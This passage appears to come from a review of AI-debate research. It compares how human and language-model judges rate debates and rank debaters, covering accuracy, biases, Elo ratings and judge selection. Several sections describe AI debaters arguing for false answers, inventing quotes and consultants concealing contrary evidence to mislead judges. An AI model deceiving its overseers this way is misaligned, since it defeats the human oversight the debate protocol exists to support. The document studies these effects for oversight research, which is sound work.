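These results transfer poorly to debate for other reasons too. Nobody in this dataset answers an objection, so the ratings don't test whether people and models agree about which rebuttals succeed. The raters judged whether a speech was a good opening, not which of two answers was correct. The machine-written speeches are also old. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new ones, and all five judge models they tried on these rated them above the expert debaters' speeches. The study had no human ratings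 of the new speeches to check this against.

### When the model already knows the answer

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the same set of questions to 507 people and eight newer or smaller judge models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale computer in 2022, able to perform a billion billion calculations per second. The false statement is that it became the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. No domain experts checked the statements.

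Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds. They wrote simultaneously, using at most 100 words per turn. Swapping the order of the arguments turned the 100 debates into 200 transcripts. Unlike the story debates, these had no hidden text or program to check quotations. Every judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

The 507 people were split across five experiments. In the simplest one, 92 people each read one debate on the statements they had just judged, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table compares the 92 people with the five commercial models in runs where the researchers didn't tell the models to start from a particular belief. The counts in the last two columns follow from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

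| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |

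Among the five models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant. Three small open models also lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Of these three drops, only Gemma's was statistically significant.

The title overstates the contrast between people and models. People corrected 35% of their wrong answers after reading the debate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each corrected 43% of theirs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of 16. These models gained little because they had few wrong answers to begin with, as Carro and colleagues also point out. Claude Sonnet 4 fits the contrast better, since it corrected only 18% of its errors and abandoned about one in ten of its right answers. People abandoned right answers at about the same rate, but they started with far fewer.

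The 16-point gain in human accuracy is also uncertain. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around the final accuracy of 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that people did better than chance after the debate. Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also judged debates individually before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. When the three groups are pooled, accuracy rises by about 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the final figure is clearly above chance.

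Carro and colleagues compare people and models by their accuracy and don't report how often a person and a model gave the same verdict on the same debate. The 33.7% agreement rate in their paper is between two model judges that the researchers instructed to hold opposite beliefs. The data and code are public, so readers may be able to calculate human–model agreement if the records link each verdict to a transcript.

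Even without that calculation, the accuracies rule out high agreement. If the 92 people and GPT-5.2 had judged the same transcripts at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on between 48% and 67%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the range is 54% to 62%. On these questions, a strong model and an ordinary reader would disagree on at least a third of debates, and the model would usually be right when they did.

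In Khan and colleagues' story debates, people judged more accurately than the model. The difference probably comes from what the judge knew beforehand. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, people were right 60% of the time and the model 48%. Debate raised both figures by 28 points. A model can't know the plot of a story it hasn't seen, so it has to base its verdict on the transcript. But it may well have learned about Frontier in training, and could then reach the right verdict while ignoring the debate. Carro and colleagues similarly propose that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their minds.

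A low agreement rate on questions about public facts may reflect what the model learned in training rather than how it weighs arguments. A study of judge transfer should therefore ask both the human and the model for an answer before they see the transcript, as Carro and colleagues did, and separately analyze the questions that the model couldn't already answer.

### Errors that begin in the transcript

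A model would probably make some of the same kinds of errors as humans. Khan and colleagues examined the 161 wrong human verdicts, out of 953, in their final trial. For each one, they read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story. They labelled every contributing cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The table leaves out the rarer causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
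|---|---|---|
| The debater or consultant with the correct answer chose poor evidence | 67% | 13% |
| The debater with the correct answer didn't properly answer the opponent | 26% | – |
| Quotes could hardly demonstrate the correct answer | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The correct answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
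| The judge couldn't draw out key evidence from the consultant | – | 74% |
| The judge went along with a consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Most causes of wrong debate verdicts lie in the transcript. If the decisive quote never appears there, a model reading the same transcript won't see it either. Mistakes by the human judge were less common. Besides inattention, they included following a wrong intuition (5%), accidentally clicking the wrong answer (4%) and making an invalid inference (2%). Together, these mistakes contributed to at most 36% of the wrong debate verdicts.

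This suggests that a human and a model should be wrong on the same debates more often than chance would predict, which would give a positive kappa when verdicts are coded as right or wrong. Testing this would require checking how the model judged the debates that misled people. Perfect agreement also seems to be the wrong target. People got 12% of debates wrong, and inattention contributed to a quarter of those errors, or about 3 debates in every 100. A model that read carefully would correctly disagree with the human on some of those.

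In consultancy, by contrast, the judge typically errs because the consultant quotes passages that seem to support the wrong answer and avoids those that would refute it, and the judge's questions don't bring out the missing passages. The transcript doesn't show whether the consultant is hiding contrary evidence or none exists, so a person and a model may reach different verdicts. This fits Valentine's report of lower agreement in consultancy but doesn't prove the cause.

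Pooling verdicts also hints at which errors judges share. When Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Most human errors on a question were therefore not shared by everyone who judged it. For GPT-4-Turbo, a majority vote over repeated readings raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points, and using more than three votes didn't raise it further. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because each person had read a newly generated debate while the model reread the same one. Khan and colleagues leave open how much of the human improvement came from correcting judges' mistakes and how much from correcting weak debating. But if a model repeats its errors on every reading, taking more votes from it wouldn't reduce its disagreement with people on the same transcripts.

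### Length, position and unverified quotes

Other disagreements come from biases in the model judges. Khan and colleagues found that their judges, all models from 2023, favored longer arguments, were influenced by an answer's position, gave weight to quotes they had been told not to trust, and were overconfident.

The researchers tested the preference for length by instructing Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and having the six resulting versions debate each other on 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the versions that wrote more were more successful. When a debater revised its argument in response to criticism, the argument usually became longer and won more often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had become better. They therefore asked for 100 words and rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150 words.

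People may also like longer arguments, but perhaps because such arguments are easier to judge rather than more persuasive. Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% found debates with longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. People and weak models seem to differ more clearly in how they respond to extra rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became considerably less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed steady. None of the 16 human judges said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

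Position bias varied widely between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias of the judges that Khan and colleagues tested. An untuned version of GPT-4 always chose answer A, which made it useless as a judge. The paper is inconsistent about how GPT-4-Turbo compares with people. The main discussion describes their biases as similar, but a figure caption describes the human bias as minimal compared with the models' bias. Readers therefore can't assume that position bias explains disagreements between people and GPT-4-Turbo.

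The 2026 results show that the problem persists in small models. Carro and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83.3% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These figures imply that each model chose the statement whose argument came first in about 70% of all debates. Gemma did so slightly more often when that statement was false, so its verdicts seem to have depended little on the content of the arguments. A person who was always right would have agreed with Gemma on 68% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

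The open models lost accuracy after reading debates, mostly on transcripts where the argument for the true statement came second. Carro and colleagues found no significant order effect for Claude Sonnet 4 in their tests, which gave it an instructed starting belief. The direction of the bias also varies. In an earlier study of sequential debates, where the second speaker sees the first argument before replying, Carro's group found that judges favoured the second speaker. A correction worked out for one model and debate format may fail with another, so Carro and colleagues recommend presenting every debate in both orders.

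Trust in unverified quotes matters most in debates about a hidden text, because verified quotes are the judge's only direct contact with the story. The model judges sometimes trusted unverified quotes despite their instructions. In the questionnaire, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotes to decide. The list of human errors has no category for accepting an unverified quote, although some human judges agreed with consultants who had no plausible evidence.

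As a debater, GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotes, while weaker debaters tended to supply quotes that were invented or barely matched the story. A model judge and a human judge who respond differently to unverified quotes would therefore have more chances to disagree when the debaters are weak.

Ordinary prose can also mislead a model judge. Khan and colleagues ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because a debater defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote anything. The researchers used both quotes and arguments in their main experiments because people find that format more natural to read. Human and model verdicts might have agreed more on quotes-only transcripts, which leave less room for rhetoric, but those transcripts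 are a less realistic test of how either judge responds to an argument.

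## Do humans and models rank debaters in the same order?

Researchers also use a judge's verdicts to compare debaters. Khan and colleagues advise developers to optimize a debater's win rate rather than the judge's accuracy. Counting wins requires no answer key. It also exposes a common failure, in which a model assigned the wrong answer concedes. Conceding raises the judge's accuracy but lowers the debater's win rate. If human and model judges rank debaters in the same order, developers could do most of the work of comparing and improving debaters without people. Two experiments from 2024 offer some direct evidence on whether the rankings match.

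### From win rates to Elo ratings

A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have two debaters argue each question twice, exchanging answers in between, and average the two win rates. If debater X beats debater Y in 80% of debates when X has the correct answer and in 45% when X has the wrong one, X's win rate is 62.5%. (This exchange produces new arguments. The swap that offsets position bias only reorders existing ones.)

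Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise many win rates with one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted win rate of the first against the second is

ω₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%. X's win rate of 62.5% corresponds to a lead of 89 points. Only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers set one debater's rating to zero. Khan and colleagues used the plain version of Claude 2.1 for this.

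Their tournament had 20 debaters, all built from four language models. Most used one of two techniques. In best-of-*N*, the debater writes *N* arguments and another model selects the most persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, another model criticises the argument and the debater revises it. Playing every pair would have taken 190 matches, so the researchers ran four rounds of a Swiss tournament, 40 matches in total, pairing debaters who were close in the standings and hadn't met. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time.

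Because 20 ratings are unlikely to reproduce 40 win rates exactly, the researchers looked for the ratings that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. For example, three versions of Claude 2.1 all played each other. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, best-of-16 beat best-of-4 in 55.6% of debates, best-of-4 beat a version that used two critiques in 58.7%, and best-of-16 beat the critique version in 63.1%. The first two results imply rating leads of 39 and 61 points, or 100 in total, but the third implies only 93. Fitting these three matches alone by least squares gives ratings of 0 for the critique version, 59 for best-of-4 and 96 for best-of-16. The win rates predicted from these ratings are 55.3%, 58.4% and 63.4%, each within half a percentage point of the observed rate.

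The fitting method seems to matter little, since the ranking did not change when Khan and colleagues also tried TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system. The choice of matches could matter more, because a Swiss tournament uses the judge's verdicts to decide who plays whom next. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts determined the pairings, and the other two model judges judged the same transcripts. Human judges would have to read those transcripts too, or their ratings could differ only because they had seen different matches.

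In the tournament in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), each match covers four combinations of side and speaking order, and the ratings weight each result by the probabilities the model judge gave. To produce comparable ratings, human judges would have to state their confidence as well as choose a winner.

### Rank correlation and agreement on transcripts

Two statistics compare the orders that two judges produce. Spearman's correlation uses the difference *d* between each debater's two ranks. For *n* debaters without ties it is

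ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Kendall's correlation, which Sternlicht and colleagues used for speeches, is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two judges rank four debaters and disagree only about which of the middle two is better, Spearman's correlation is 0.80 and Kendall's is 0.67. Both correlations are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

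Either correlation can be perfect while agreement on individual transcripts is poor. Suppose four debaters have ratings of 0, 70, 140 and 210 with either a human or a model as judge, and all pairs meet equally often. The higher-rated debater wins 60% of debates between debaters one place apart, 69% between those two places apart, and 77% between the first and the last. If the two judges' verdicts are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 52%, 57% and 65% of these transcripts respectively, or 56% overall, compared with 50% for coin tosses. With enough debates, both judges still produce the same ratings, because the unrelated part of their verdicts averages out.

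The contrast can be even greater when debaters swap answers. Suppose X and Y argue 100 questions twice, swapping answers the second time. On 80 questions, the human picks one answer both times and the model picks the other. On the remaining 20, both judges pick X's answer both times. The human and the model agree on only 40 of 200 transcripts, or 20%. But each gives X 120 wins and Y 80, so the two judges' ratings are identical.

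Questions resembling this first group are common in debates about values. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Every pair of models argued both sides of every question, and the judge saw the arguments in both orders. Across the 24 judgements on each question, Haiku picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, so most verdicts depended little on who was arguing. The debaters still received different ratings, with OpenAI's o3 at about 111, Claude Sonnet 4 at about 13, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash below zero. Human judges with different moral views could reject many of Haiku's verdicts and still rank o3 first. We don't know whether they would, because the study had no human judges, which Carro and colleagues list as a limitation.

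High agreement on verdicts doesn't guarantee that humans and models rank debaters in the same order. If a human gives X 52 wins in 100 debates against Y and a model gives X 48, the two judges may agree on 96 transcripts and still disagree about which debater is better. Such a reversal is unimportant when the debaters are nearly equal, but a rank correlation counts it as much as a reversal between debaters who are far apart in skill.

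Ranks also don't show how far apart the debaters are. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), six of seven model judges ranked four debaters identically, but judges that agree on the order can still produce very different ratings. In one match between a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater and a GPT-4-Turbo debater in Khan and colleagues' tournament, the weaker side won 18% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Those win rates imply rating gaps of 262 and 144 points, respectively. A developer deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost needs to know the size of the gap as well as the order.

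### Separate ratings for the correct and the incorrect side

A debater's overall rating averages over debates in which it defended the truth and debates in which it didn't. Where the correct answers are known, Khan and colleagues also fit two ratings per debater, *E*ᶜ for arguing the correct answer and *E*ᴵ for arguing the incorrect one. When the first debater has the correct answer, its predicted win rate is

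ω = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ᴵ − *E*₁ᶜ)/400))

With model judges, debaters had higher ratings when they argued the correct answer. This advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, as measured by overall rating.

When a debater faces a copy of itself, its overall win rate is 50% by definition, but the judge's accuracy depends on the gap between the debater's ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides. The formula converts the accuracies that Khan and colleagues report for debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo into these gaps. The best model judge's 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side, and the human judges' 88% to about 346 points. An overall rating would not show this difference, and the two kinds of judge could still rank every debater in the same order.

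Whether humans and models rank debaters in the same order matters for how developers use ratings. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with higher overall ratings also led model judges to more accurate verdicts when each debated a copy of itself. Kenton and colleagues, also using model judges, found the same tendency across a wider range of tasks, though it was weaker. A debater that rises in a model judge's ranking might help people less, or more, than these results suggest, depending on how much of its gain with human judges comes from arguing the correct side.

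### Three debaters before human judges

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues ran human trials of two of the weaker debaters from their tournament. Their main human trial had used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, rated 141 across the three model judges. The new trials used Claude 2.1 with best-of-4, rated 79, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, rated −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude in 59% of debates and Claude would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo in 69%.

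The human judges' results had a different pattern. Both weaker models were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants, and when they debated, judges were less accurate than in any of the researchers' experiments with GPT-4 models. But the two weaker models' results were very similar, even though 139 points separated them and only 62 separated Claude from GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that human judges would rank debaters differently from model judges, and that people and models differ in what persuades them.

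That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the experiment. Each model debated a copy of itself, so the human judges never saw Claude argue against GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers measured how often the judges were right, which depends on the gap between a debater's ratings on the correct and incorrect sides. Suppose that with human judges, Claude's ratings were 129 on the correct side and 29 on the incorrect side, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were −10 and −110. Both gaps are 100 points, so judges would be right 64% of the time with either model, yet Claude would win about 68% of debates between the two. Equal accuracy is therefore compatible with the ranking that the model judges produced. However, the model judges' results suggest that the higher-rated debater should have had the larger advantage on the correct side.

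The consultancies are more relevant because a consultant wins when the judge accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is correct, so its win rate measures persuasiveness directly. But a consultant has no opponent to rebut, and being convincing alone may not require the same skill as winning a debate. Also, when GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude was the consultant, the same model asked the questions, and a weaker questioner may have made the weaker consultant look more persuasive than it was.

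The sample was also small enough that a real difference of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment collected 519 judgements on 32 questions. If these were spread evenly over two debaters and two protocols, each combination had about 130 judgements. At accuracies near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about ten percentage points, and wider if some questions were harder than others.

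Best-of-*N* selection seems unlikely to explain why the gap between Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo was smaller with human judges than with model judges. GPT-4-Turbo selected the debaters' arguments, choosing from 16 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and only four for Claude. If this selection raised the ratings from model judges without persuading people, it should have helped GPT-3.5-Turbo more, and the gap should have been larger with human judges.

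People and model judges evidently agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the three. Khan and colleagues ran no human-judged tournament, so it is unclear whether people and models would also have agreed about the other two, and there are no human Elo ratings to compare with 141, 79 and −60.

### Two rankings of the same debates

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, computed ratings from both human and model judges. They built Agent4Debate, a system in which four agents based on a language model search for material, plan the argument, write the speech and review it. Seven versions, each based on a different model, competed in 200 debates alongside two simpler baseline systems and ten experienced human debaters. The ten humans shared a single rating. The 66 motions came from major Chinese debating competitions and had no answer key.

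Three experienced competition judges voted on every debate, and an automatic judge called Debatrix evaluated each debate three times. Debatrix prompts a language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to assess the arguments, sources and language before it chooses a winner. Zhang and colleagues fitted one set of ratings to the human verdicts and another to Debatrix's. They used maximum likelihood, which finds the ratings that make the observed results most probable, and gave clear results more weight, with 0.95 for a 3–0 vote and 0.73 for a 2–1 vote.

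| Participant | Debatrix-Elo (rank) | Human-Elo (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Debate, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1034 (1) | 1041 (1) |
| Agent4Debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1033 (2) | 1031 (2) |
| Agent4Debate, Qwen2-72B | 1023 (3) | 1000 (6) |
| Agent4Debate, GPT-4o | 1022 (4) | 1029 (3) |
| Agent4Debate, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1012 (5) | 1000 (5) |
| Agent4Debate, GLM-4-Air | 1012 (6) | 972 (8) |
| Agent4Debate, DeepSeek-Chat | 1004 (7) | 972 (9) |
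| Baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 982 (8) | 991 (7) |
| Human debaters | 978 (9) | 1006 (4) |
| Baseline, DeepSeek-Chat | 954 (10) | 963 (10) |

Zhang and colleagues describe the two rankings as highly consistent, especially at the top. The rankings in the table give a Spearman correlation of 0.73 and a Kendall correlation of 0.60. They disagree on the order of nine of the 45 pairs of debaters, and five of those nine pairs include the human debaters. Without the human debaters, the correlations rise to 0.90 and 0.78.

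Agreement on single debates was lower. When no human debater took part, Debatrix and the human judges agreed 66% of the time, and the human judges agreed among themselves 74% of the time. So the rankings of the nine automated systems matched well even though the two kinds of judge disagreed on about a third of the debates behind them. Over all debates, agreement with Debatrix was 56%, while agreement among the human judges was 73%. (These figures are rough. Zhang and colleagues count ties as agreement, and they report only 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate. If no others involved people, Debatrix and the judges must have agreed on almost none of those 30.)

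The most informative difference between the rankings is where they place the human debaters. In their 30 debates against Agent4Debate, Debatrix gave them 14% of the available points and the human judges gave them 41%. Zhang and colleagues suggest several reasons. Speech-recognition software transcribed the human speeches, and errors and verbal tics in the transcripts lowered the language score. People also rarely cite sources when they speak, and the human judges cared more about logic and rebuttal. A model judge may therefore rank debaters well when they write in similar styles but badly when one has an unfamiliar style, which would be a problem when comparing a conventional debater with a new kind.

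The order among the automated systems is uncertain. Under Debatrix, the seven versions of Agent4Debate lie within 30 points of one another, but their 95% confidence intervals extend more than 60 points above the rating and about 20 below. Under human judges, the seven versions span 69 points, which is enough to separate Gemini 1.5 Pro from GLM-4-Air and DeepSeek-Chat but not to order most of the versions in the middle. Another 200 debates might well produce different correlations. The Debatrix interval for the human debaters extends 550 points below their rating. *RankJudge* (2026), which uses Elo to rate judges rather than debaters, found a milder version of this effect, with wider intervals at both ends of the table. This happens because a participant that wins or loses nearly every match provides little information about how far it is from the others.

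The two sets of ratings in the table are also safer to read as rankings than as predictions of who would win. The human debaters' Debatrix-Elo is about 42 points below the average for Agent4Debate. On the usual Elo scale, that gap corresponds to a win rate of 44%, but the human debaters received 14% of the points.

### Subjects, beliefs and cycles

Agreement between human and model judges also varies by subject. Zhang and colleagues give separate ratings for motions about facts, policies and values. Spearman's correlation between the human and model ratings is 0.49 for facts, 0.65 for policies and 0.58 for values, compared with 0.73 overall. On factual motions, GLM-4-Air came second with Debatrix and ninth with the human judges. Each subject had fewer debates, so random error would lower these correlations even if the judges' preferences were the same across subjects. But a developer who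 wants a debater for factual questions can't rely on the overall figure.

Carro and colleagues (2025) split each model's ratings by whether it was arguing for the position it had favoured before the debate. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own position. The researchers also gave GPT-5-chat unlabelled pairs of single arguments by the same model, one for its own position and one against it. GPT-5-chat generally found the arguments against the model's position clearer and more relevant. The two tests used different judge models, but the task also changed, from choosing a side after a whole debate to comparing isolated arguments. If a human rates the quality of arguments while a model picks winners, their rankings may differ because they were asked different questions.

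Elo also assumes that debaters can be ranked on a single scale. Suppose that, in one judge's verdicts, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each in 60% of debates. The best-fitting ratings are all equal, so they predict 50% for every match and miss each result by ten percentage points. A second judge who finds all three debaters equally persuasive would produce the same ratings, so the two judges would appear to agree perfectly even though only the first saw any difference. Such a cycle could occur if, for example, one debater's style exploited a weakness that only one opponent had.

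Khan and colleagues' published results contain no cycle among any three debaters who all faced each other, under any of the three model judges. This is weak evidence against cycles, because only nine of the 1,140 possible trios all faced each other, and most of those were variants of one base model. Human judges could produce cycles where a model doesn't, or the reverse. Comparing win rates match by match, as well as ratings, would reveal such differences.

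## How do the human judges' expertise, beliefs and reading time change the result?

The human judges of Khan and colleagues' story debates were right 88% of the time. They had completed a week of training and a week of testing, and they spent several minutes on each transcript. Crowd workers given 90 seconds per transcript, or people with firm opinions about the subject, might have reached different verdicts on the same debates. A model's measured agreement with humans would then have changed too, even with the same model verdicts.

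### How researchers select and train judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each recruit judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, each judged 24 of the hard story questions without seeing the answers. The researchers then dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other recruits and everyone whose written explanations they had rated low, which left 21 judges.

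The researchers didn't select recruits for accuracy, but they later found that ranking them by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement. The filter therefore probably removed the less accurate judges, which affects any comparison with a model.

Suppose that the 21 selected judges are right in 88% of debates and the other nine recruits in 75%, and that everyone's errors are independent. Two people drawn from all 30 would agree on 73% of debates, and two of the selected judges on 79%. A model that is right in 76% of debates would agree with the average recruit on 68% and with a selected judge on 70%. Keeping only the selected judges would therefore widen the gap between how often humans agree with each other and how often they agree with the model from about 5.5 points to about 9, only because the selected judges agree with each other more often and not because the model's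 verdicts have changed.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used a larger and less practised group of judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of the 400 workers who took a qualifying test of ten questions about short passages, 249 scored above the 90% threshold and 194 took part. Freelance writers produced one argument for each of two answers to a QuALITY question, and attached up to three short quotes. About one task in ten was an attention check, in which the wrong answer came with quotes or arguments from an unrelated question. Workers who failed too many checks lost access to the task.

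Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected judges more strictly for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, a follow-up in which other writers rebutted the original arguments. They chose 32 of 144 applicants from a freelancing site, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had done best once they could consult the story. They therefore used the answer key to select judges, which Khan and colleagues avoided doing.

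In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues told workers after every task whether they had been right, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points as workers gained experience. Khan and colleagues stopped giving this feedback after the first week to limit learning during the experiment.

A model judge usually gets no practice. The closest equivalent is to put solved examples in its instructions. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo up to four earlier debates with the correct answers, its accuracy rose by about six points. More examples didn't help further, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate. Comparing trained people with a model given no examples therefore can't separate the effect of preparation from other differences between humans and models.

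Accuracy varied much more among the 21 selected judges in consultancy than in debate, so the choice of judges seems to matter more in consultancy. The variation came from sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer, which some judges detected far more often than others. A study with only a few human judges could therefore report quite different human–model agreement in consultancy depending on which judges it hired.

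### Judging skill and subject knowledge

"Expertise" can mean skill at weighing arguments or knowledge of the subject. Khan and colleagues' story questions isolate the first, because outside knowledge hardly helps with them. The experienced competition judges who assessed Zhang and colleagues' debates were skilled at weighing arguments, whatever they knew about the motion.

On a real-world question, an expert can ignore the debate, and so can a model that could answer correctly without it. Agreement with lay readers is therefore better evidence of how the model handles arguments. But if the human supervisor will be an expert, the model has to match an expert's verdicts. None of the four studies in this section compared subject experts with lay readers on the same transcripts.

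Judging skill may combine several abilities. In the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues tested workers with the story alone, with the story and quotes, and with the story, quotes and arguments. Workers who were accurate with the story alone also tended to be accurate when they had the arguments, with a correlation of 0.43. The researchers suggest that some people were better at finding the right words to search for. Judges who can't see the story can't use that ability, so accuracy on this kind of task is an imperfect guide to who will judge hidden-text debates well.

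### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' beliefs affect their verdicts. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who trusts masks in general could easily get wrong.

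GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued both sides in debate and one side in consultancy. It could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false version of a claim. Judges marked the claim true or false at the start, asked questions between rounds, and answered again at the end. The researchers collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
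|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The improvements reported in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy misled them. A test of whether belief changed the advantage of debate was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

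Sceptics also ended up with the consultant's answer less often than mainstream judges, in 67% of sessions compared with 78%, calculated from the counts in the paper. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 61% of sceptics kept their answer, compared with 39% of mainstream judges. The sceptics may have been more suspicious of an AI adviser, which helps when the adviser is wrong half the time. If so, the relevant difference between the groups is how much they trusted the adviser rather than their opinions about the virus.

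These results are a weak test of the effect of prior belief because the groups were almost equally accurate before they read anything. A person's general view of vaccines or masks evidently does little to predict whether they will judge a specific claim correctly. Confidence in the specific answer may matter more. In debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had started with at low confidence, 50% at moderate confidence and 33% at high confidence. The low-confidence figures are consistent with a group of as few as 30 sessions, so the trend is only suggestive.

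Groups with similar accuracy can still reach different verdicts. If both groups had judged the same debates, they could have agreed on anywhere from 40% to 98% of them with accuracies of 71% and 69%. A model could therefore match one group well and the other badly without this showing in the accuracy figures.

Some of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy may come from who the judges were. All 68 people did the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They don't seem to have known more about the claims, though, since their accuracy before the sessions was only two points higher.

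### Models with human personas

If human verdicts depend on who is judging, telling a model whom to imitate might help it match them. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas copied from the human judges, including their age, gender, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19. They reran every claim a person had judged, with and without the persona, and counted how often the model's final answer matched the person's.

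| Model judge | Agreement with people in consultancy | Agreement with people in debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 52.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 64.7% | 66.1% |

Giving the model personas brought its verdicts closer to the human judges' verdicts in consultancy, where agreement had been near chance, but not in debate. In debate, agreement rose slightly with mainstream judges, from 65.5% to 67.2%, and fell with sceptics, from 70.4% to 64.8%. Each group had a little over 200 sessions, so changes of this size could easily be noise.

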